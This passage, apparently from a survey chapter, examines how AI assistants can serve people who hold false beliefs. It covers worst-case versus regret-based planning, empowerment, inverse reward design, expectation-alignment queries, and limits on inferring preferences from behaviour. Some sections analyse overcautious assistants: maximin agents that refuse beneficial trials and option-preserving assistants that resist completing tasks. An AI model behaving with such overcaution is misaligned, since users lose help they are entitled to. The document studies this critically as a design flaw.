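Worst-case planning can give up a great deal to avoid an unlikely loss. Suppose that in the two-plan example, one person in twenty is mistaken enough to respond badly to plan 1. Plan 1 is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 on average, while plan 2 is worth at most 8. A maximin planner still chooses plan 2, even though plan 1 has the higher average as long as fewer than a third of people respond badly to it.

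Villin and colleagues found a stranger form of overcaution in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, players get 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over three rounds, the worst partner for a maximin agent is one who always defects. Training concentrated on that partner, so the agent mostly learned to defect and never learned how to respond to someone who cooperates. Villin and colleagues point out that another policy could have had the same worst-case guarantee and done better with everyone else.

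One reply is to make the set of responses smaller. Engineers who design aircraft and vehicles already limit the human actions they guard against, and Bajcsy and Fisac hope that AI models trained on large amounts of human behaviour will make these limits more realistic. But the guarantee covers only responses inside the set, so with a smaller set the assistant can help typical users more but gives less protection to a user whose false belief nobody anticipated.

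Bajcsy and Fisac also propose keeping the cautious policy as a backup. An ordinary policy does the task, and a safety filter checks each action before the AI takes it. The filter allows the action if the cautious policy could still keep the person safe afterwards, and replaces it otherwise. They prove that this avoids failure as long as the AI starts in a safe state, the filter's predictions are accurate and the person takes only allowable actions. The proof covers only failures that the AI can recognise, not harm that its internal picture leaves out. They say that engineers have so far built such filters only for physical systems, such as robots, not for conversation.

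Another reply is to minimise regret, the gap between what a policy achieves with a given person and the best any policy could have achieved with them. Suppose a careful person responds well to either plan and a confused person responds badly to either. Suppose also that we replace plan 2 with a weaker plan, worth 6 with the careful person and 5 with the confused one.

| | Careful person | Confused person | Guarantee | Largest regret |
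|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Weaker plan | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

Maximin selects the weaker version of plan 2, which is worth 1 more than plan 1 with the confused person but 4 less with the careful one. Minimax regret, which makes the largest regret as small as possible, selects plan 1. Both rules would select the original plan 2, worth 8 or 7, because its largest regret would be 2, compared with 3 for plan 1.

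Minimising regret also works when some users can't be helped. If a user undoes everything the assistant does, every policy has the same poor result with that user. A maximin assistant may then have no reason to prefer one policy to another, however much the policies differ for everyone else. Regret with such a user is zero under every policy, so an assistant that minimises regret can ignore that user and concentrate on people for whom its choice matters.

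Villin and colleagues trained policies with both rules, then tested them on the prisoner's dilemma with 512 new partners similar to the training ones. The scores over three rounds were as follows.

| What training aimed for | Average score | Worst-case score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee (maximin) | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Smallest regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Best average with an even mixture | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

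Training to minimize regret halved the largest regret and lowered the guarantee only slightly. In the cooking game, though, it did worse than maximin on most measures. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible result with each partner, and Villin and colleagues could only estimate these results in that game.

Another oddity of minimax regret, long noted by its critics, is that its choice between two plans can depend on a third that it rejects. If the last example also included a plan worth 0 with the careful person and 12 with the confused one, the largest regrets would be 8 for plan 1, 7 for the weaker plan and 10 for the new one. The rule would then switch from plan 1 to the weaker plan.

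The assistant could also learn about the person. Suppose it faces the original two plans ten times with the same person, whose beliefs don't change. It could try plan 1 once, keep it if the person responds well, and otherwise switch to plan 2. With a careful person, this scores 100, compared with 80 for using plan 2 every time. With a confused person, it scores 4 + 9 × 7 = 67, compared with 70. A strict maximin assistant refuses the trial because it would lower the guaranteed total from 70 to 67. A regret-minimising assistant runs the trial because the trial's largest regret is 3, compared with 20 for always using plan 2.

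Being able to learn is therefore not enough to stop an agent from being overcautious. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could react to everything their partner had done, but the maximin agent still never learned to deal with cooperators. An agent also has to be able to experiment without risking too large a loss. If a bad response to plan 1 caused a loss of 1,000, the trial's largest regret would be 1,007 and both rules would reject it.

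### Helping without estimating goals

All these methods still need to know how good each outcome is for the person. Some researchers avoid even that by having the assistant increase the person's control over what happens. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this control, which they called empowerment. In a state s, it is

max_{p(a)} I(A; S′ | s)

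Here A is the person's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I is their mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the state from knowing the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action leads with certainty to a different state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. Someone facing four unlocked doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. Unlocking a fifth door to another room raises this to about 2.3 bits, regardless of which room the person wants.

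Yuqing Du and colleagues applied the idea to assistance in *AvE* (2020). They argued that goals are hard to infer when there are many candidates or when the right one may be missing from the list, and demonstrated their method with people steering a simulated craft. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate a similar quantity in more complex settings, including a cooperative cooking game. With either method, the assistant doesn't have to decide what the person values, so it can't mistake a false belief for a preference.

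Empowerment measures what people could bring about with their actions, whether or not they know which action does what. A person facing four doors has 2 bits of empowerment even if they are wrong about where every door leads. Correct signs on the doors would help them a lot but leave their empowerment at 2 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has no direct reason to correct their mistake.

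Keeping options open can also conflict with finishing a task. A cook who wants soup eventually has to use up the tomatoes, which rules out a salad, and an assistant that aims only to preserve options may resist that step. How strongly it resists depends on how far ahead it looks, and so does its help with false beliefs. An assistant that looks far enough ahead might refuse to pour petrol for the man who thinks it is gin, because a poisoned man has little control over anything. If the bottle held water, the assistant would have no such reason to correct him.

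## Expectation alignment: finding the mismatch and asking about it

People who give an instruction have usually imagined what will follow from it. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore treat a stated goal as the output of a plan the person made using their own model of the task, including what the assistant can do and how the world will respond. Expectation alignment works backwards from the stated goal to the outcomes the person expected the plan to produce.

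### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method, in which a robot treats the reward function it is given as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function with maps of dirt and grass in mind. The robot later meets lava, and if it takes her function literally, it may drive straight through. Since her maps had no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't infer from the weight she wrote whether she minds lava.

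Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights that describe what she wants, and M̃ the world she had in mind. A route ξ with features φ(ξ) is worth w*ᵀφ(ξ) to her. The robot assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

where the average runs over the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. Here a larger β means a more careful designer, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. An exact calculation would compare Alice's function with every other function she could have written, so the robot uses approximations. In one of them, it works out how it would have behaved on Alice's maps and treats that behaviour as β demonstrations of what she wants.

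The robot then draws a sample of possible weights and applies maximin to them, so it will usually detour around lava if some of the weights penalize lava heavily. In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps, this kept robots off the lava much more reliably than following the written reward. It helped even when the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground, although every method did worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier. But a robot this cautious also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving the problem.

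Inverse reward design allows Alice one false belief, that her robot will never meet lava. Otherwise it assumes that she understands the world she has in mind, that her reward function works nearly as well there as any could, and that the robot knows which world it was. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly adds the assumption that the designer knows the true reward function, at least implicitly. In the experiments, Alice's maps were accurate but incomplete. Someone who confuses two switches, by contrast, is wrong about the environment they are planning in, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work.

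### What the person expected

Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework has two models of the task. D^H is the person's model of what the robot can do and what its actions lead to, and D^R is the robot's own model. The two share states and a starting point but can differ in everything else. The framework also has a set of the person's expectations, E^H, each of which constrains how often the robot should visit certain states. The frequency x(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits counting for less. For example, "stay out of the nursery" becomes x(nursery) = 0, and "go to the kitchen" becomes x(kitchen) > 0.

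The framework applies even if people don't think in these terms. They could in principle provide the list instead of a reward function, but it might be very long, and they would leave out anything they believed impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

Three definitions connect expectations with rewards:

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if, in D^H, every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations.
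- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if, in D^R, at least one optimal policy for it would break an expectation.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all the expectations in D^R.

The third definition doesn't require the policy to score well on the stated reward. The robot uses the person's beliefs to interpret the reward function and its own beliefs to choose a policy. Under Abram Demski's policy alignment, the robot would use the person's beliefs for both.

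### Can one reward function suit both models?

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function is both acceptable to the person and right in the real environment. Their proof uses the supervisor with the two switches. The supervisor believes switch A leads to the safe end state and switch B to the unsafe one, but the reverse is true. The supervisor expects the agent to visit the safe state and never the unsafe one.

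The agent makes one choice and can do nothing afterwards, so a reward function amounts to two numbers, r_A for pressing A and r_B for pressing B. The supervisor will accept a reward function only if it makes A an optimal choice in their model, which requires r_A ≥ r_B. The rewards are the same in the real environment, so A is also optimal there, even though it leads to the unsafe state. Every reward function the supervisor would accept is therefore misspecified. If r_B > r_A, the agent would press B and reach safety, but the supervisor would reject that reward function as a mistake.

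Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single true reward function for both models, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design. Their example doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because the proof works only if rewards attach to pressing switches. Suppose the agent instead receives 1 for being in the safe state and −1 for being in the unsafe one. The supervisor accepts this reward function, expecting the agent to press A, but the agent presses B and ends up safe. Such a reward fits their framework, which counts visits to a state by the actions an agent takes there. An end state therefore needs at least a "stay" action, which could carry the reward. They also attach rewards to states in their experiments.

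Inverse reward design could also handle the switches, but only if its M̃ were the supervisor's confused model and its features described end states. In that model, a reward for pressing A leads to safety, so the robot would infer that the supervisor values safety, and it would press B. If the features also recorded which switch the agent pressed, the evidence would fit a supervisor who wants A pressed just as well as one who wants safety, and the robot would have to ask.

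The theorem still holds, though, because a different example proves it even when rewards can attach to end states. A parent wants a machine to decide fairly which of two children, Maya or Leo, gets the last ticket. The parent thinks button A tosses a fair coin and button B always picks Leo. In fact B tosses the coin and A always picks Maya. Let m and l be the rewards for Maya and Leo winning. For the parent to accept the reward function, and for the robot then to press B, we need

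r_A + (m + l)/2 ≥ r_B + l

r_B + (m + l)/2 > r_A + m

Adding the two inequalities gives r_A + r_B + m + l > r_A + r_B + m + l, which is impossible. Rewards for the winner alone can't make a fair draw better than both certain results, because the draw's value is halfway between theirs. The reward function therefore has to favour a particular button, and the parent would favour the wrong one.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues found a related result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Their example has two states and two actions. In one environment, the first action keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other state. In another environment, these effects are swapped. The task is to take the first action in one state and the second action in the other. Rewarding the agent for being in a particular state produces this behaviour in either environment, but that state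 is different in each, so no single reward on states works in both. They conclude that a designer must know exactly which environment the agent will inhabit. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a shared reward function for a finite set of environments whenever one exists.

These results are a good reason not to use a confused person's reward function unchanged in the real environment, but they don't show that the person lacks stable preferences. The supervisor wants safety in both models, and a reward written in terms of safety would express that. But someone who is sure what the switches do has no particular reason to write the reward that way.

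### From a stated reward to a few questions

The query algorithm looks for two kinds of expectation: goal states, which the robot must visit, and forbidden states, which it must avoid. It assumes that the robot knows D^H and that the person expects it to follow some optimal policy. Most of the work is linear programming, a standard way to maximise a weighted sum when all the constraints are linear. The constraints here ensure that visit frequencies come from a possible policy. For every state s,

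Σ_a x(s, a) = [s = s₀] + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s)

The left side is how often the agent acts in s. The right side is the discounted arrivals from other states, plus 1 if s is the starting state. A policy's value is Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), which is also linear. The robot proceeds as follows.

1. It computes the best value that the stated reward allows in the person's model.
2. For each state, it checks whether any policy with that value visits the state. If none does, the state might be forbidden. The person can't have forbidden a state that some optimal policy visits, or they would have rejected the reward function.
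3. For each state, it checks whether any policy with that value avoids the state. If none does, the state might be a goal.
4. It switches to its own model and looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If there is one, it follows that policy without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, it finds the policy with the smallest total shortfall and asks about the states where that policy falls short: "do I need to visit this state?" or "do I need to avoid it?"
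6. It turns each confirmed expectation into a fixed requirement, drops the rest, and repeats the search. If no policy meets the fixed requirements, it has found that it can't do what the person expected.

One constraint, as printed in the paper, requires only that visits to a goal be at least 0. Every policy satisfies this, so a working program needs a small positive minimum instead.

Suppose an owner rewards a robot for reaching the kitchen. The owner thinks the corridor is the only way there, but furniture blocks it, and the robot knows a way through the garden. In the owner's model, every optimal policy passes through the corridor and reaches the kitchen, and none enters the garden. The robot therefore treats the corridor and the kitchen as possible goals and the garden as possibly forbidden. It can't satisfy all three, so it asks the owner which ones matter. If the owner cares only about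 the kitchen, the robot goes through the garden. If the owner wants it to reach the kitchen and stay out of the garden, it reports that it can't do both.

Looking at the high and low numbers in a reward function is a poor substitute for this procedure, because people often reward steps along the way as well as the goal, and they may give no reward for something they think is bound to happen.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, with five random versions per size. The simulated person was wrong about things like where obstacles stood, which doors the robot could use or whether a moving walkway existed. A program answered the algorithm's questions by looking up the person's true expectations. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

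| Task | Grid | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the method without questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Even for the walkway, the robot asked only 14 questions, although it could have asked about 121 squares. An older query method, which chooses questions to reduce the largest possible regret, solved none of the problems within the limit of 30 minutes each.

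The last column comes from a version of inverse reward design that Mechergui and Sreedharan modified by leaving out its inference about rewards. They gave it the lists of possible goals and forbidden states, and it assigned high rewards to the goals and negative rewards to the forbidden states. It took less than a second, not counting the time to make the lists. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of asking about uncertain expectations, but it doesn't test inverse reward design as originally described.

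### When the person supplies a plan

*Goal Alignment*, the earlier paper with the example of the robot that can't climb ladders, applies the same idea to planning problems without rewards or probabilities. A state is a list of facts that are true, such as "the tea is ready", and a goal is a set of facts that the plan must make true. The user states part of the goal and gives a plan. The robot simulates the plan in the user's model and records the facts that would be true at the end. If the plan achieves the user's full goal in that model, the goal must include every fact the user stated, and any other facts in it must be among those the robot recorded.

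If the robot can make the whole list true, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it estimates how likely each fact f is to belong to the goal:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β · |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|)

C counts the actions in a plan, π_H is the user's plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and f. A fact is more likely to matter if it explains why the user's plan was longer than necessary. Suppose the user gave seven steps when three would have been enough to make any tea. If good leaves require all seven, they get a weight of 1. With β = 1, a fact that adds no steps gets a weight of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. Using the ladder also explains the extra steps, so it gets a high weight too, and only the user can say that it doesn't matter.

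The robot first asks about the facts most likely to settle whether it can achieve the goal. It stops when the user insists on something impossible, when the confirmed facts can't all be true together, or when it finds a plan that achieves every fact the user hasn't ruled out. In the tea example, it needed 4.2 questions on average over ten runs. The general problem is at least as hard as classical planning, which is PSPACE-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

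Mechergui and Sreedharan tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, ten times each. In 13 of them, the robot didn't need to ask any questions because it could achieve the whole result the simulated user expected. The hardest problem, about planetary rovers, took an average of 29.3 of 55 possible questions and about 35 seconds. The method avoided few questions when there were few to ask. In one block-stacking problem, the robot asked 7.3 of 8 possible questions on average.

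Mechergui and Sreedharan created the simulated users' mistakes by randomly deleting some of the conditions that actions require, some of the facts that actions undo, and one fact from each stated goal. Real misconceptions probably have more of a pattern. A robot that avoids asking questions by reproducing the whole expected result may also waste effort on details that nobody wanted.

### Asking about ends

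As with the tank, a person's mistake affects their answers about means, but asking about ends can reveal it. Wording still matters, even when the question is about a state. The owner who thinks the corridor is the only way to the kitchen might take "do I need to go through the corridor?" as a question about the route and say yes. The robot would then record the corridor as a fixed requirement and wrongly report that the task is impossible.

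*Goal Alignment* offers a better model with the question "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" The robot could likewise ask, "if I can get to the kitchen another way, do you mind if I skip the corridor?" The owner then learns that another way may exist, and only has to say whether the corridor matters in itself.

Such a question could help the man who mistook petrol for gin. In his model, drinking gin and drinking from this bottle always go together, so either could be his goal. A robot that knows what the bottle holds can't provide both. It can ask whether he minds if the gin comes from a different bottle, and he presumably doesn't. This works only if the robot's states distinguish gin from the contents of the bottle. The framework assumes that the person and the robot describe the world with the same states, or at least that each of the robot's states corresponds to one of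 the person's.

Some of people's answers about what they want will still rest on false beliefs. The owner may say "keep out of the garden" because they think it is muddy, when someone has since paved it. The robot will then obey a rule the owner would drop if they knew. Asking why would help, as would mentioning the paving before asking what the owner wants. No fixed list of questions guarantees that the robot has found something the person wants for its own sake, but each reason the person gives is another belief the robot can check.

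Demonstrations raise a similar problem when they show too little of some features of a task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that detects which features these are, explains the gap in plain language, and requests demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward function better than random requests or passive observation. The method addresses gaps that arise because some features are hard to demonstrate or because training didn't cover every situation. A teacher who is wrong about what the arm's movements do could still give a misleading demonstration, even if the robot asks for exactly the right one.

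### When to explain instead

*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) distinguishes behaviour that changes the other party's model of the task from behaviour that takes that model into account. An assistant that tells the user which switch fills the tank changes the user's model, while one that silently presses the right switch takes the model into account without changing it.

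If the user will never touch the tank again, silent correction may be enough, but a user who comes back every day will repeat the mistake. If explaining takes three times as much effort as asking a question, explaining once takes less effort in total from the fourth visit on, provided the user believes the explanation. Explaining also makes sense when the assistant can't meet an expectation, since the person has to know why before they can choose something else. Zahedi and colleagues include a true model of the task that neither party knows, so the assistant's model may be wrong, and an explanation gives the user a chance to object. A user who hears "the left switch drains the tank" can answer that an electrician rewired it yesterday.

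A useful explanation has to address what the listener currently believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) draws on psychology to argue that a robot needs to recognise when its user is wrong about a fact. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) suggests a way to measure whether a remark helps. The robot estimates what the user would believe about the robot's plan and beliefs after hearing the remark, then calculates the cross-entropy between that estimate and the truth. If only the plan is in doubt, the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the user gives to the real plan. A remark that raises that probability to 0.9 leaves about 0.15 bits, while one that raises it to 0.5 leaves 1 bit. Remarks score well on this measure if they help people understand the robot, but people sometimes have a greater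 need to learn something about their own task.

### The price of certainty

The query algorithm keeps asking questions until it finds a plan that meets every expectation not yet ruled out, or establishes that none exists. The burden of answering can outweigh the benefit of the right plan. In the tank example, the right result is worth 10 and each question subtracts 1. At that rate, the average of 14.3 questions in the largest walkway grid would leave the user 4.3 worse off than if the robot had done nothing. An assistant could instead weigh the burden of each question against the expected loss from guessing, but the algorithm has no probabilities for calculating that loss. It also adds up shortfalls without weighting them by severity, so visiting a flower bed counts the same as visiting a fire.

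The robot can also ask too little. If the person doesn't know about a walkway, no optimal policy in their model uses it, so the robot treats places reachable only by the walkway as possibly forbidden. If it can meet all the expectations by a longer route, it takes that route and never mentions the walkway. People's expectations reflect what they believe is possible, so an assistant that only meets those expectations may miss something they would much prefer.

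The most serious difficulty is that the robot needs the person's model before it can infer any expectations. In the experiments, it had the exact model. Suppose the tank assistant wrongly believes that a user has confused the switches. The user says "press left" because they want the tank drained. The assistant infers that they expect a full tank, finds that pressing right will fill it, and detects no conflict. It presses right without asking, and the user loses 10. The algorithm is guaranteed never to break an expectation only if the robot is right about the person's model and about how the person expects it to plan, and if the person answers truthfully.

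Mechergui and Sreedharan relax the assumption about planning in an extension, where the person may expect any policy that is good enough, rather than only the best. A state then counts as a possible goal if at least one such policy visits it, and as possibly forbidden if at least one avoids it. These lists grow, so the robot may have more to ask about.

A similar change would help with uncertainty about the person's beliefs. The tank assistant could keep both models of the user, one in which the user confuses the switches and one in which they don't. Under the first model, the user may want a full tank, and under the second, an empty one. The assistant can't produce both, so it has to ask which the user wants, and the answer also shows which model was right. This protects the user only if one of the assistant's models is close to the truth. Researchers have proposed learning such models from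 people's behaviour, but behaviour depends on preferences as well as beliefs.

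## Can beliefs and preferences be told apart from behaviour?

Suppose two people carry umbrellas on the same morning. One thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and values staying dry in the rain at 50. The other thinks the chance is 0.5 and values staying dry at 20. Each expects to gain 10 from the umbrella and will carry it whenever the trouble of doing so is less than 10. An observer who sees only these choices can't tell the two apart.

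An assistant that serves actual preferences needs to know which of the two people it is packing for. Suppose it knows that the real chance of rain is 0.1 and that carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 3. The umbrella is worth 5 to the first person and 2 to the second, so the assistant should pack it only for the first. Policy alignment avoids this problem because the product of believed probability and value is the same for both people.

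### Exchanging probability for utility

More observations would help in the umbrella example if they included the right kinds of choice. But a result that *Policy Alignment* credits to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker shows that the ambiguity can remain even when the observer knows everything about how a person ranks the possibilities. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, including propositions about their own acts, by how much they would welcome learning that each is true. The value of a proposition A is the average utility of the worlds w in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities:

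V(A) = Σ P(w)U(w) / Σ P(w), with both sums over the worlds in A

Set the scale so that utility averages 0 over all worlds. Now pick a number c small enough that 1 + cU(w) is positive in every world, and define new probabilities and utilities:

P′(w) = P(w) · (1 + cU(w))

U′(w) = U(w) / (1 + cU(w))

The product of probability and utility stays the same in every world, and the new probabilities still add up to 1. The value of each proposition changes from V(A) to V(A) / (1 + cV(A)), which increases with V(A), so the propositions stay in the same order. With c = 1/20, the following two people have identical rankings.

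| World | First person's probability and utility | Second person's probability and utility |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.25, 20 | 0.5, 10 |
| Neutral | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 |
| Bad | 0.5, −10 | 0.25, −20 |

For example, learning that the bad world is ruled out is worth 10 to the first person and about 6.7 to the second. Learning that the good world is ruled out is worth about −6.7 to the first and −10 to the second. Both people would find the first piece of news welcome and the second unwelcome.

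An assistant with its own probabilities would have to treat these people differently. Suppose a plan really has a 50% chance of leading to the good world, a 40% chance of the bad one and a 10% chance of the neutral one. The plan is worth 6 to the first person and −3 to the second, so only the first is better off with the plan than with a guaranteed neutral world.

Demski gives the example of an agent that cares only about love and seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. It may think a world without love is extremely unlikely, or it may not care what happens in such a world. Either explanation fits all its choices.

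The result assumes a perfectly coherent person who judges acts in Jeffrey's way, so the ambiguity doesn't come from human error. No exchange would be possible if utilities had neither an upper nor a lower bound, because 1 + cU(w) would then be negative somewhere for any c other than 0. The two people in the table have the same rankings only because they assign different probabilities. If both accepted the assistant's figures for the plan, the first would want it and the second wouldn't. An observer who can establish some of a person's beliefs independently can therefore start to work out that person's utilities.

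### Any preference fits any behaviour

Real people also plan badly, forget things and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the ambiguity becomes complete if an observer makes no assumptions about how people go wrong. They describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. (Here p is a rule, not a probability.) The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality, including the effects of false beliefs. The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

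p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can produce π regardless of the reward function. The user who says "press left" at the tank could therefore fit any of these descriptions, or many others.

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| A full tank | Sensibly, but with the switches confused |
| An empty tank | Sensibly, knowing the switches |
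| A full tank | As badly as possible, knowing the switches |
| To say "left" | Sensibly |
| Nothing in particular | By saying "left" whatever the goal |

Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, leaves some ambiguity. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, but this is harmless because the assistant's best action stays the same too. Another ambiguity arises when the observer has seen a rational person in too few environments, and more observation can remove it. More observation doesn't help separate beliefs from preferences, since the observer here already knows what the person would do in every situation.

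Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how large the assistant's regret could be, meaning how far its result could fall short of the best possible one. For any policy the assistant chooses, some reward function consistent with the behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose a simple theory from the many that fit the same data. By the same reasoning, it seems natural to reject the explanation that a user deliberately chooses badly as overcomplicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

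A program that specifies a planner and a reward function needs only a few extra lines to produce the person's policy, so no explanation of this kind can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Adding a few lines to that description, however, can produce a useless explanation. One gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and uses a planner that takes the most rewarding action at each moment. Another gives a reward of 0 for everything and uses a planner that always produces this policy. Both are within a few lines of the shortest possible explanation.

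Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. In the opposite explanation, the person hates everything they seemed to want and pursues it anyway, because the sign of the reward function is reversed and the planner reverses it again before choosing. This explanation is only two minus signs longer than the original.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character and every other explanation takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take only short programs. They prove that in such a language, the sensible explanation can be at most slightly simpler than its simplest rivals. They also argue, but don't prove, that it is more complex than those rivals,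 because it has to include a great deal of information about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

In a shorter online version of the argument, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until someone else presses a second, and then switches to a third. That person might have overridden the agent's wishes, freed it to do what it always wanted, or changed what it enjoys. The agent's complete program is only a few lines long, but reading it doesn't show which of these happened.

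Readers of that post thought a few obvious constraints might be enough. One suggested requiring the planner to be good at maximising the reward and quick to compute, but suspected this would favour goals people pursue only as means to something else. Another thought he could reject the perverse explanations because he had picked up a knife that morning to make a sandwich and hadn't stabbed himself. That inference already assumes that people usually avoid what they hate. Armstrong replied that ruling out particular reward functions is easy, but a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The discussion didn't settle how many constraints an assistant would need.

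Armstrong and Mindermann call such constraints normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. People routinely work out what others want and often agree about it, which in their view shows that people share such assumptions. Their theorem still allows an assistant to infer that the man who mistook petrol for gin wants gin, but the assistant needs to start with something like the assumption that people rarely want to drink petrol, which it can't learn from watching people alone.

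### Building false beliefs into the model

One way to add assumptions is to list the mistakes a person might make and work out which combination of mistakes and preferences best explains what they do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its simulated people walk around a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. They are Boltzmann-rational relative to their own beliefs, which may be false. They also multiply the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. This discounting can lead a person to set out for a vegetarian cafe, pass a donut shop and stop there instead. Only some of the simulated people foresee this and avoid the shop.

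The program starts by treating every combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience and error rate within set limits as equally likely, then applies Bayes' rule to the person's route. In one case, the person takes the long way round to the vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. They may have been avoiding the donut shop on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. If they were confident that the noodle shop was open, the program calculates that the route is most plausible for someone who likes noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, the route gives no information about how much they like noodles.

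Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against people's judgements. They asked 40 people to explain the long walk to the cafe and another 31 to explain a walk that ended at one donut shop when another was closer. In each case, the program and the participants had the same three kinds of explanation as the most plausible, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In a further test, 50 people saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The program gave this a probability of 0.59, because a person who takes a detour around donuts may be trying to avoid being tempted by them.

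The 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, a range that includes an even split, so it is weak evidence that people share the program's conclusion in that case. None of these tests can show that either the program or the participants were right, because the walkers were fictional. Evans and colleagues say that future work should find a better standard than human judgement. If people reach their judgements through shared normative assumptions, the program's agreement with them suggests that it contains similar assumptions.

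The program also works only if its list includes the mistake the person is making. *Policy Alignment*'s agent that ignores evidence about love, for example, would still have two good explanations. Researchers sometimes simplify the list further. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with a general formula for inferring a person's goal together with the history of their beliefs:

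P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ Σ P(goal) · P(s₀) · P(b₀ | s₀) · Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, goal) · P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) · P(bₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, bₜ is what the person believes about it and aₜ is what they do. The sum is over possible histories of the world, and the product is over time steps. The paper assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly, so bₜ always equals sₜ. This makes the calculation easier but removes the false beliefs that an assistant would need to find.

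### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

If an assistant already knows what someone is trying to do, that person's mistakes can reveal what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this to learn a person's internal dynamics, meaning what the person thinks each action will lead to. They first watch the person attempt tasks with known rewards, then look for the transition probabilities that would make the person's actions close to optimal. They can then use these probabilities to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

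Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that the person plans almost optimally given their own picture of the world, and that this picture doesn't change. It also requires knowing the real dynamics, so that the assistant can correct for the difference between them and the person's picture. Even with these assumptions, one task may not be enough to identify what the person believes. If they are always trying to reach the same spot, anything they do would fit a belief that every action leads there. The method therefore uses several tasks with different goals.

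They also test a restriction on what the person may believe, which is that the person expects each action to have the real effect of some available action, though possibly a different one. Someone who confuses the tank's switches fits this restriction exactly, because pressing left does what they expect pressing right to do. In simulations, both the extra tasks and this restriction made the learned beliefs more accurate, although the restriction helped only when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

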